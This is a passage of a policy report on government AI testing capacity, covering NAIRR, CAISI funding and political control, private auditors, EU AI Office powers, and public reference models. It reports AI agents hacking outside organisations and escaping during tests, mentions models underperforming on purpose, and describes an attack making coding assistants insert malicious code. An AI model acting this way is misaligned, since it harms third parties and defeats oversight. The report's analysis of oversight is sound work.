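Isambard-AI could supply the NAIRR pilot's original allocation in about nine days. Donations have since added a good deal. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, which almost doubles the original amount.

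The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* announced the pilot's first projects. Antypas reported that the pilot had approved 350 projects from more than 600 requests by April 2025. It had supported more than 800 by September 2026, according to NSF.

These totals don't show how many of the projects concern AI safety. At the start, the NAIRR Pilot's call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed testing and evaluating AI systems first among its research aims. NSF now lists interpretability, security and trust last among the programme's four goals.

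Some of the safety work is directly useful to testers, though. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that looked normal. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine and alter the internal calculations of very large models without owning the chips to run them. It needs a model's weights, so researchers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

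### What the tested developers contribute

Companies and non-profits give NAIRR goods and services rather than cash. NSF lists what each partner promised during the pilot. These are the main contributions from large developers, with two from hardware and cloud companies for comparison:

| Contributor | Contribution | Relation to government testing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models including OpenAI's | Testing agreement with CAISI |
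| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving colleges | Testing agreement with CAISI |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | Testing agreement with CAISI |
| Google | Software licences, data tools, and help with competitions and attacks on models to find weaknesses | Testing agreement with CAISI |
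| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Develops large models |
| Amazon | Cloud credits and services for at least 20 projects | Develops models and rents computing to other developers |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing | Sells chips to developers |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 hours | Rents out computing |

Microsoft's cloud credits create little dependence for someone testing an open-weight model, who could move to another cloud if Microsoft withdrew.

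OpenAI's credits are different because they pay for access to the model under test. At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, $1 million would pay for only about 32 runs of the 71-task cyber test with 50 million tokens per attempt, shared among every researcher in the programme. No developer on the list offers the weights of a closed model.

### Whether any government tester uses NAIRR

Federal agencies can apply to use NAIRR, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), which also lists universities, non-profits, state and local agencies, and start-ups as eligible. But there appears to be no public record of CAISI or any regulator using NAIRR to test a model. NSF lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, as a partner that advises on testing, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, as a partner that shares its test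 methods with researchers.

The rules help to explain this. Reviewers decide once a month, and an applicant who misses the deadline on the 15th waits about six weeks for an answer. CAISI could avoid that wait by winning a 12-month award in advance. A harder problem is the first call's requirement that all results be "open and publishable", which would suit a public benchmark but not a test of how well a model helps someone build a weapon.

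NAIRR Secure, a branch of the pilot led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, is exploring protected computing for sensitive data. Much of what companies have contributed to it is for medical records. Antypas listed demand for secure resources and a need for faster access among the lessons of the pilot's first year.

NAIRR therefore helps government testers mostly indirectly. It trains people and supports research on methods that CAISI can later adopt, but it does not give CAISI computers to run models on.

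### Laboratories, intelligence agencies and the June order

CAISI rents cloud servers to run open-weight models and accesses closed models through cloud services. The much larger public machines belong to the Department of Energy. Its nuclear security agency tested a Claude model in a top-secret environment in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Argonne planned to open Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 2026, followed by Solstice, with more than 100,000. Even Equinox would have nearly twice as many chips as Isambard-AI, and newer ones. Neither the department nor CAISI appears to have announced that CAISI will use these machines.

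The security agencies now run the most sensitive cyber testing, through the classified process under Executive Order 14409. They and the Treasury set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the government's 30 days of early access apply only to models above it. The "trusted partners" who receive those models next include companies that run critical infrastructure. The NSA's director, who decides which models are covered, also decides when to share results with developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd.

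The advantage of this arrangement over CAISI's usual one is that the NSA can write tasks no developer has seen, because it has offensive hackers, classified knowledge of foreign attacks and its own secure computers. But the government has not said whether developers deliver their model weights or only a connection to the model, and a connection could expose those tasks to the developers.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors would fit into this process without adding much private influence. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University already work for the agencies involved, have secure facilities and face contractual limits on outside work. The government would keep the final decision. The proposal would add a step to a process that may last only 30 days, though the centres could check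 the benchmarks before any model arrives.

### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the total to about $15 million a year. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

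The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added. That cut could make it harder for CAISI to borrow staff and equipment from NIST's other laboratories.

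The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has lobbied for more NIST funding, estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. The "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models. The "equipped" version, at $84 million, would test more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies and carry out all of CAISI's tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

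IFP's largest line in the bigger budget is $24.6 million for staff to develop tests and standards. It allows $13.7 million for staff to run tests and monitor the field, $10.2 million for those who share findings and work with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing outside experts into government. Leadership and support staff come on top. It then adds 10% of staff costs for overheads, and takes 10% of that sum for contractors and grants and 8% for compute. Working back from the totals, and assuming the same percentages for both versions, gives:

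| | Limited ($ million) | Equipped ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20.0 | 64.7 |
| Overheads | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Contractors and grants | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Compute | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Total | 26.0 | 84.0 |

IFP puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000, including a salary of $195,200. The limited version would therefore employ about 57 people and the equipped one about 185. These estimates are rough because IFP applies the same salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

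The budget line for compute looks low. The yearly programme of cyber tests on 20 closed models was estimated earlier to cost $3 million with Claude Fable 5.2 and $12.5 million with GPT-6 Cyber. The limited centre could afford neither, and the equipped centre could afford only the first. Both would also need to rent chips for open-weight models. Free tokens from developers would fill the gap but make the centres somewhat less independent.

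IFP is probably right that staff will be the largest expense. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI would benefit from more money and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors the bill to give CAISI a basis in law, told the same hearing that CAISI will need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. Obernolte had proposed raising that to $100 million when the House science committee considered the bill in June, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by appropriators.

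The difference between $84 million and $100 million matters little at this stage, since CAISI has less than a fifth of either. With a budget of $20 million, it could do somewhat more of its present work but still could not pay for the limited centre in IFP's estimate.

### Political control

More money would make CAISI less dependent on developers, but CAISI would still depend on the administration that runs it. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

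In June, US government testers were reportedly told to stop publishing assessments while officials put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report links the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a legitimate reason to withhold some details but a poor reason to stop publishing altogether, because a report can give a model's overall score without including details of the attack.

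In his 30 June letter, Budd argued for publication on different grounds. He wrote that open findings help private evaluators improve their own work, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the agency.

CAISI published reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, between July and September. It does not appear to have published an assessment of an American closed model since the June order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story dated 8 November, says the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and has no permanent leader. Taken literally, the first claim conflicts with the July to September reports, but it may refer to the weeks since then or to the centre's work on American models.

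According to the same PBS News story, *AP sources* (2026), the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. This could give the centre's findings more weight, but it could also make it harder for staff to deliver a result the White House doesn't want.

So far CAISI's evidence has had little influence on major decisions. CAISI seems to have run its own tests only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among the president's advisers. Its sources also say that CAISI has continued to test frontier models. The government can therefore still produce evidence, but the public can now see much less of it.

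The testing framework that the White House completed in August under the order is another example. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued federal agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

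Secrecy makes sense for the test tasks and perhaps for the exact threshold, but it is much harder to justify for the procedure. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long testing lasts and what happens after a worrying result, and doing so wouldn't help any attacker. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model was released because it passed or because someone overruled the testers.

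Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with dangerous secrets. Officials could still suppress a report after either change unless the law also required CAISI to publish.

### Private auditors or a state tester

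The rival proposal would have private auditors do most of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that outside auditors should check developers' claims about safety and security using deep access to confidential information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer.

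The White House has moved partly in this direction. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Private auditors have some advantages over government testers. They can pay more than the civil service, and a president can't dismiss their directors. They may also have more money. METR received $71 million in commitments over six months, almost five times CAISI's annual funding, though donors may have meant the money to last for years. An auditor can also examine how a company guards its weights or responds to incidents, which a test of the finished model doesn't measure.

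The main objection is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that expects to lose the contract over a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings. METR relies on donations instead, but still counts free access to models as a conflict of interest. Auditors also need the developer's permission to see anything unless a law grants them access, and most lack the classified knowledge to judge how much a model could help with weapons.

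A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan combines the two approaches. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, and CAISI would issue the licences and oversee the auditors. As drafted in July, the bill would not make developers follow their auditors' recommendations. But it would let the government remove a careless auditor, which the developer has little reason to do.

To do that job well, CAISI would need to test some models itself, because it couldn't detect a weak scaffold or a test run on the wrong version from auditors' reports alone. It could retest a random sample. If auditors examined 20 models a year and CAISI repeated the cyber tests on four of them, the retests would cost about $600,000 with Fable 5.2 or $2.5 million with GPT-6 Cyber at the prices above.

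If CAISI gave each model a one-in-five chance of a retest, it would catch a persistent fault fairly quickly. If an auditor made the same mistake on ten models, the chance that CAISI would retest at least one of them is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Random retests would be less likely to catch a single dangerous error, so CAISI should always retest the most capable models and choose only the others at random.

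This seems a better use of a small public budget than duplicating every private test. It would still need people who can run a difficult evaluation, tasks that the auditors haven't seen, and access that the developer can't refuse. CAISI has the first two on a small scale, but developers can still choose whether to give it access to closed models.

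## The EU AI Office: legal power to test and the capacity to use it

Developers can legally refuse testing by CAISI, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that refuse its tests. The Commission's AI Office would run the tests or hire others to run them.

### When the Commission may test, and what it can demand

The main rules are in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101*, its official online text of the EU AI Act.

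The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over the technical documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

Under Article 92, the Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. It needs one of two grounds:

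- the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying
- the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU.

The systemic-risk ground is more useful for early warning because the Office doesn't have to exhaust its requests for documents first. The most obvious trigger is an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but the Office can act without one. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when the powers took effect.

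Article 92 mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, goes further and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, and sometimes more.

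On paper, this deals with most of the weaknesses of testing through a developer's API:

| Weakness | What the Commission can demand | What it may still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits cut long runs short | A minimum speed and throughput | Very little |
| Filters and refusals hide a model's ability | Access without constraints that "materially impede" the test | That the developer has removed all of them |
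| The developer can read the test | Logging switched off | That it really is off |
| The wrong version may be answering | Access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure | Very little, if the testers can inspect the servers |
| The developer can withdraw access | Access by a fixed deadline | That the developer would rather comply than pay a fine |

The Commission still depends on the developer in every case, because the Act doesn't set up a public laboratory or require developers to deposit a copy of their weights with the Commission. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on a Commission server or permission to examine the weights at the developer's office. The Commission would have to specify which in each decision.

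The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a list it has compiled through an open call, or use ordinary procurement. The developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert is not independent or not qualified.

A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Article 101 also sets the 3% ceiling for refusing access, although Christoph gives it as 1%.

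A fine would come too late to make a test go ahead, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or change the fine afterwards. For urgent dangers, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

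So far the Office has preferred dialogue with developers to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### Who would do the testing

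In spring 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen was replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

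Politis reported that the safety unit and the Office's regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people by August. The Commission hopes to add about 40 in 2027. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), these posts are subject to the EU budget and come with one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so well under 40 of the new staff will be testers.

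Even if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted 200 in these two units. The Office now also supervises AI products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms.

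Hiring has been slow for reasons that the Office can't easily change. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. That is good pay for an academic, but leading AI companies offer technical staff many times as much. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025.

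The Office told Transformer that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. The following spring, it had closer to 140. Applications for its lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating models, closed in December 2024. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser, which seems to be the same post.

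### The €9 million tender

The Office has bought in much of the expertise it lacks. Its tender for technical help with AI safety was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover different risks:

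- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN)
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which concern AI's effects on society.

The sixth covers software for testing agents. The online post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the value of four lots: €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control, and €1.2 million for manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

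For each risk, the contractor first runs workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what results should raise concern. It then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure and report template. It also briefs the Office on new developments and carries out difficult studies on request, which may include uplift studies that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

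FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the CBRN work with SecureBio and SaferAI, and has three subcontractors. The work will last three years, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also attack models to find weaknesses for the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis leads the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) announced the award.

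Contracting out this work is sensible, since a unit of 40 people can't keep specialists in every kind of weapon. But the budget is small, at about €3 million a year over three years. That is roughly what the tokens alone would cost for the 20-model programme estimated earlier, at the lower of the two prices. The money can pay for building good tests but not for running them often and at full length. The developer might pay to run the model, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation contains a rule on this.

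The Office also risks losing the knowledge behind the tests. An official who receives only the finished test and a score doesn't know why a question is hard or which wrong answers are nearly right, as the biologist who wrote it does. If the Commission acted on that score, the developer's lawyers would probably challenge the questions, and the Office would have to defend them, perhaps after the contractor had moved on to other work. The Office could reduce this risk by having its own staff help to write each test and then run it themselves before relying on it. It ran part of the cyber tests in the 2025 joint exercise, so it has some experience to build on.

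### Conflicts of interest among contractors

SecureBio (2026) describes the European contract as its second major government award for biological tests, after one from CAISI. Both governments get an experienced supplier, but if SecureBio misjudged which laboratory skills matter most, the American and European tests could have the same flaw.

Technopolis has a milder conflict of interest. It helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to comply with the Act, and it is now designing a "technical compliance toolkit". Because the firm worked on the Code, it may be slow to point out any part that doesn't work.

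A contractor that also earned money from developers would be a bigger worry. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with AI companies, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave the Commission with almost nobody to appoint, since few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, according to Christoph.

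The rule also seems to omit firms that only write the test questions. These firms could influence the result as much as the experts it covers, who carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf. The Commission could at least publish its test writers' financial ties to developers.

### What computers the Office can use

The clearest public sign of testing infrastructure at the Office is the sixth lot of the tender, which includes "Cloud infrastructure support". Europe also runs large public supercomputers through a joint programme called EuroHPC, but there appears to be no public record of the AI Office having time on them for testing.

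The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) gives public computing a purpose other than testing. The Commission has granted EuroHPC computing time to a consortium that will build an open-source European model. It has also proposed a law that would allocate EU computing to frontier AI projects.

The plan includes a secure testing platform with simulated networks, due by the end of 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research centre will run it to test whether AI can help defend hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Participants will arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs. The Commission states that the platform is not meant for evaluating models under the AI Act, arguing that judging a model's usefulness takes different skills from judging its dangers. That is partly true, but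 a realistic simulated network is expensive to build and could serve both purposes, so it would be wasteful to keep the AI Office from using it.

The Office could rent servers to test an open-weight model, as CAISI did, so a lack of chips is not its main problem. Computing would matter more if the Commission demanded a copy of a closed model's weights, because it would need a machine secure enough to hold them.

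### The evaluator planned for 2027

Most of the leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and the European Commission called it "a matter of urgency" to have some of this expertise in Europe. It therefore promised in the action plan to fund an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks. The Commission will use a dedicated call to choose who sets it up, and expects it to be operating in 2027.

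Despite its name, this will be a third-party evaluator, not a laboratory inside the AI Office. Much of its work will be helping developers comply with the Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to use qualified outside evaluators and to pass any reports to the Office. The new body would give these developers a European option. It could also warn the Commission of new dangers, but would have no power to certify models. The Commission's description does not specify a budget, staff numbers or computing capacity.

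It also leaves open who would pay for each test. If developers did, the new evaluator would have the same problem as other auditors, whose clients can take their business elsewhere if they dislike the findings. The Commission would also find it harder to use the evaluator for enforcement, because every contract with a developer would count against the evaluator's independence when the Commission wanted an expert for an Article 92 evaluation.

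The simplest solution would be for the EU to pay for all of the new body's work. The Institute for Progress estimated that a well-equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. Even at that price, the new body would cost far less than the "hundreds of billions of euro" that European frontier AI is expected to require, according to the same action plan.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

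The first serious trial of these powers may come from the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

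As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings. It had sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. The implementing regulation allows the Office to use its Article 92 powers to test a model before formal proceedings begin.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could also argue about dates, because their duties under the Act began in August 2025 but the Commission's power to fine them began a year later, after the incidents. A misleading answer to the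 October requests would be much easier to punish because it would clearly fall within the new powers.

The Office would need several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Main evidence | Could the Office produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | The developers' transcripts and network logs | No, but it could compare them with the victims' records |
| What risks had the company considered? | Internal assessments and messages | No |
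| Were there other incidents? | A search of past transcripts | Only with the developer's data, though it could design the search |
| Would the model do it again? | Reruns in a simulated environment | Yes, with access to the same model |
| Do the safeguards now work? | Replays of the incidents with filters and monitors on | Yes, with access to the safeguards |

The first two questions would probably decide the legal case, and the companies hold almost all the evidence on them. The Office can still check some of it. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, should have its own record of when the agents arrived and what they took. But Article 91 applies only to model developers, so the Office would need the victims to cooperate voluntarily.

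Searching for other incidents is mainly a problem of scale. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained four other serious cases, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. The Office would do better to write its own search and have the developer run it on the full set while Office staff watched. The Office could then check that the search found all four known incidents.

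Testing whether a model would do it again is the part that most resembles an ordinary evaluation. The Office could build a simulated version of the incident with AISI's free software, as AISI did with its own. Getting the right model would be harder, because the Office would have to make OpenAI bring back the research model it has quarantined. OpenAI might reply that the Act exempts unreleased research models. Testing the nearest public model would be easier to arrange but would show much less about what happened in July.

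The Office could produce useful evidence on safeguards with fewer resources. For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked three of its incidents, and the Office could check this by obtaining the original transcripts and replaying them through those filters. This would take a few technical staff and very little computing, and the Commission would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

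This work requires people who can read agents' transcripts and notice when a developer's explanation doesn't fit, but it doesn't require a supercomputer. The Office probably has enough of these people for two investigations. It would have more trouble running them while also testing each new frontier model.

The AI Office may also face political pressure. Schwab and colleagues estimate that France's Mistral falls below their threshold for a frontier developer, which leaves the EU with none of its own, so its main targets will be foreign companies. They cite Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach, who argues that enforcing the Act against such companies is politically fragile.

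The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it will open cases fairly quickly but take much longer to finish them. Christoph writes that it began proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking effect in August 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably still be open when the new European evaluator is due to start work.

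## Publicly trained reference models

The EU AI Office can order a company to provide access to a model and its technical documents, but it would still have little to compare its test results with, because frontier developers keep most of their data and methods secret. Overseers could compare companies' models against a reference model, which a public body trains, or pays others to train, with data, methods and computing that anyone can inspect.

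Downloaded models can't fully replace a reference model. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 and alter it, but it couldn't read the text Z.ai trained it on, or train a second copy with one part of the training left out.

### Who wants public models, and why

Many calls for publicly funded models are about who supplies AI and have little to do with checking it. Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, named after the aircraft maker that European governments built up together, proposes a public venture that would combine public benefit with a credible business model. *AI as the “New Air”*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, proposes a European public model to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and make it cheaper for small firms to enter the market. The post calls this model a "trusted baseline", in the sense of a base for building products.

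Proposals written for overseers appear to be rarer, and no government seems to have commissioned a general-purpose model mainly to compare companies' models against. The closest proposals leave more of the work to the companies. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it. The company would produce the analog by distillation, training a small model on the large one's outputs, and outside researchers would apply what they learned from it to the original. An analog might carry over some of the company's secret methods, which a public body can't copy, but outsiders would have to trust the company that the small model resembled the large one.

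OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead use a shared measurement, comparing their models by how well they predict text. He published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

### Finding leaked test questions

A company's model may score lower on a new private test than on an old public one either because its training text included the old questions or because the new test is harder. A reference model can help separate these explanations because its builders can search its training text for the old questions and remove them.

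Suppose the company's model scores 85% on the old test and 65% on the new one, while the reference model scores 60% and 55%. The reference model has seen neither test, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of the difference in difficulty. The unexplained part of the company's drop is

(85 − 65) − (60 − 55) = 15 points.

If the four scores are independent and each test has 200 questions, this figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, just small enough to distinguish the figure from chance variation. With 100 questions per test, the margin would be about 18 points, and the overseer couldn't draw a conclusion from the figure.

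The method fails when the reference model is too weak. For example, a model that could solve almost none of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified or PortBench would not help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much worse on PortBench.

A public body that knows a model's training data could also measure how much leaked test questions raise the model's score. It could train two copies, put the questions into the training text of only one, and compare their scores. It could then vary how often the questions appear, or reword them.

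Public models can also help outsiders work out what kinds of data a company used. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid, the building block of proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict it, though not when Tu shuffled the sequences. No other company's model in the comparison could. Tu used open protein models as a benchmark, and found that Fable 5.2 beat all of them and Opus 5.5 matched the largest. The Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that became public only in August 2026, after their training had ended, so they can't simply have memorised these. This is good evidence of training on a type of data, but it doesn't show that any particular test question leaked.

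### Predicting what a company's model should score

A very low score can mean that a model is weak, that its filters interfered, that the tester reached the wrong version, or that the model underperformed on purpose. An overseer who knew roughly what score to expect would know when to look more closely.

The expectation would start from pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this by the loss, also called log-perplexity:

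L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a passage the model has not seen before, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.7 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens, since e^0.7 is about 2.

A public body would train several small models with different amounts of computing and fit a curve to their losses, commonly of the form

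L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the number of operations used in training, E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α come from the fit. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computing would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Extending the curve gives the loss to expect from a larger model, and past models show roughly what test scores go with it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

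Comparing losses between companies takes care because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look better. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

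The overseer would also need the company's cooperation. The loss describes the model after pretraining, not the version customers use, and calculating it requires probabilities that many APIs hide. The overseer would also have to know how much compute the company used. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages of training and on text written by other models, and official counts often leave out the compute these require.

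### Experiments that need a second version of the model

The strongest case for public training comes from controlled experiments. In October 2026, AISI published a good example, a study of protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. The models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

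That argument is hard to test on a developer's own model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, filtered viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further and improved some of its abilities with viruses. But nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been with the full data, so nobody can tell how much ability the filter removed or how much of that the researchers restored.

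Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues therefore trained both versions themselves on Isambard-AI for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They used one standard design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full data and the others on copies with some sequences removed. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1% of the data), and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

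Filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. One test measured the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results. For the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed performance on other proteins.

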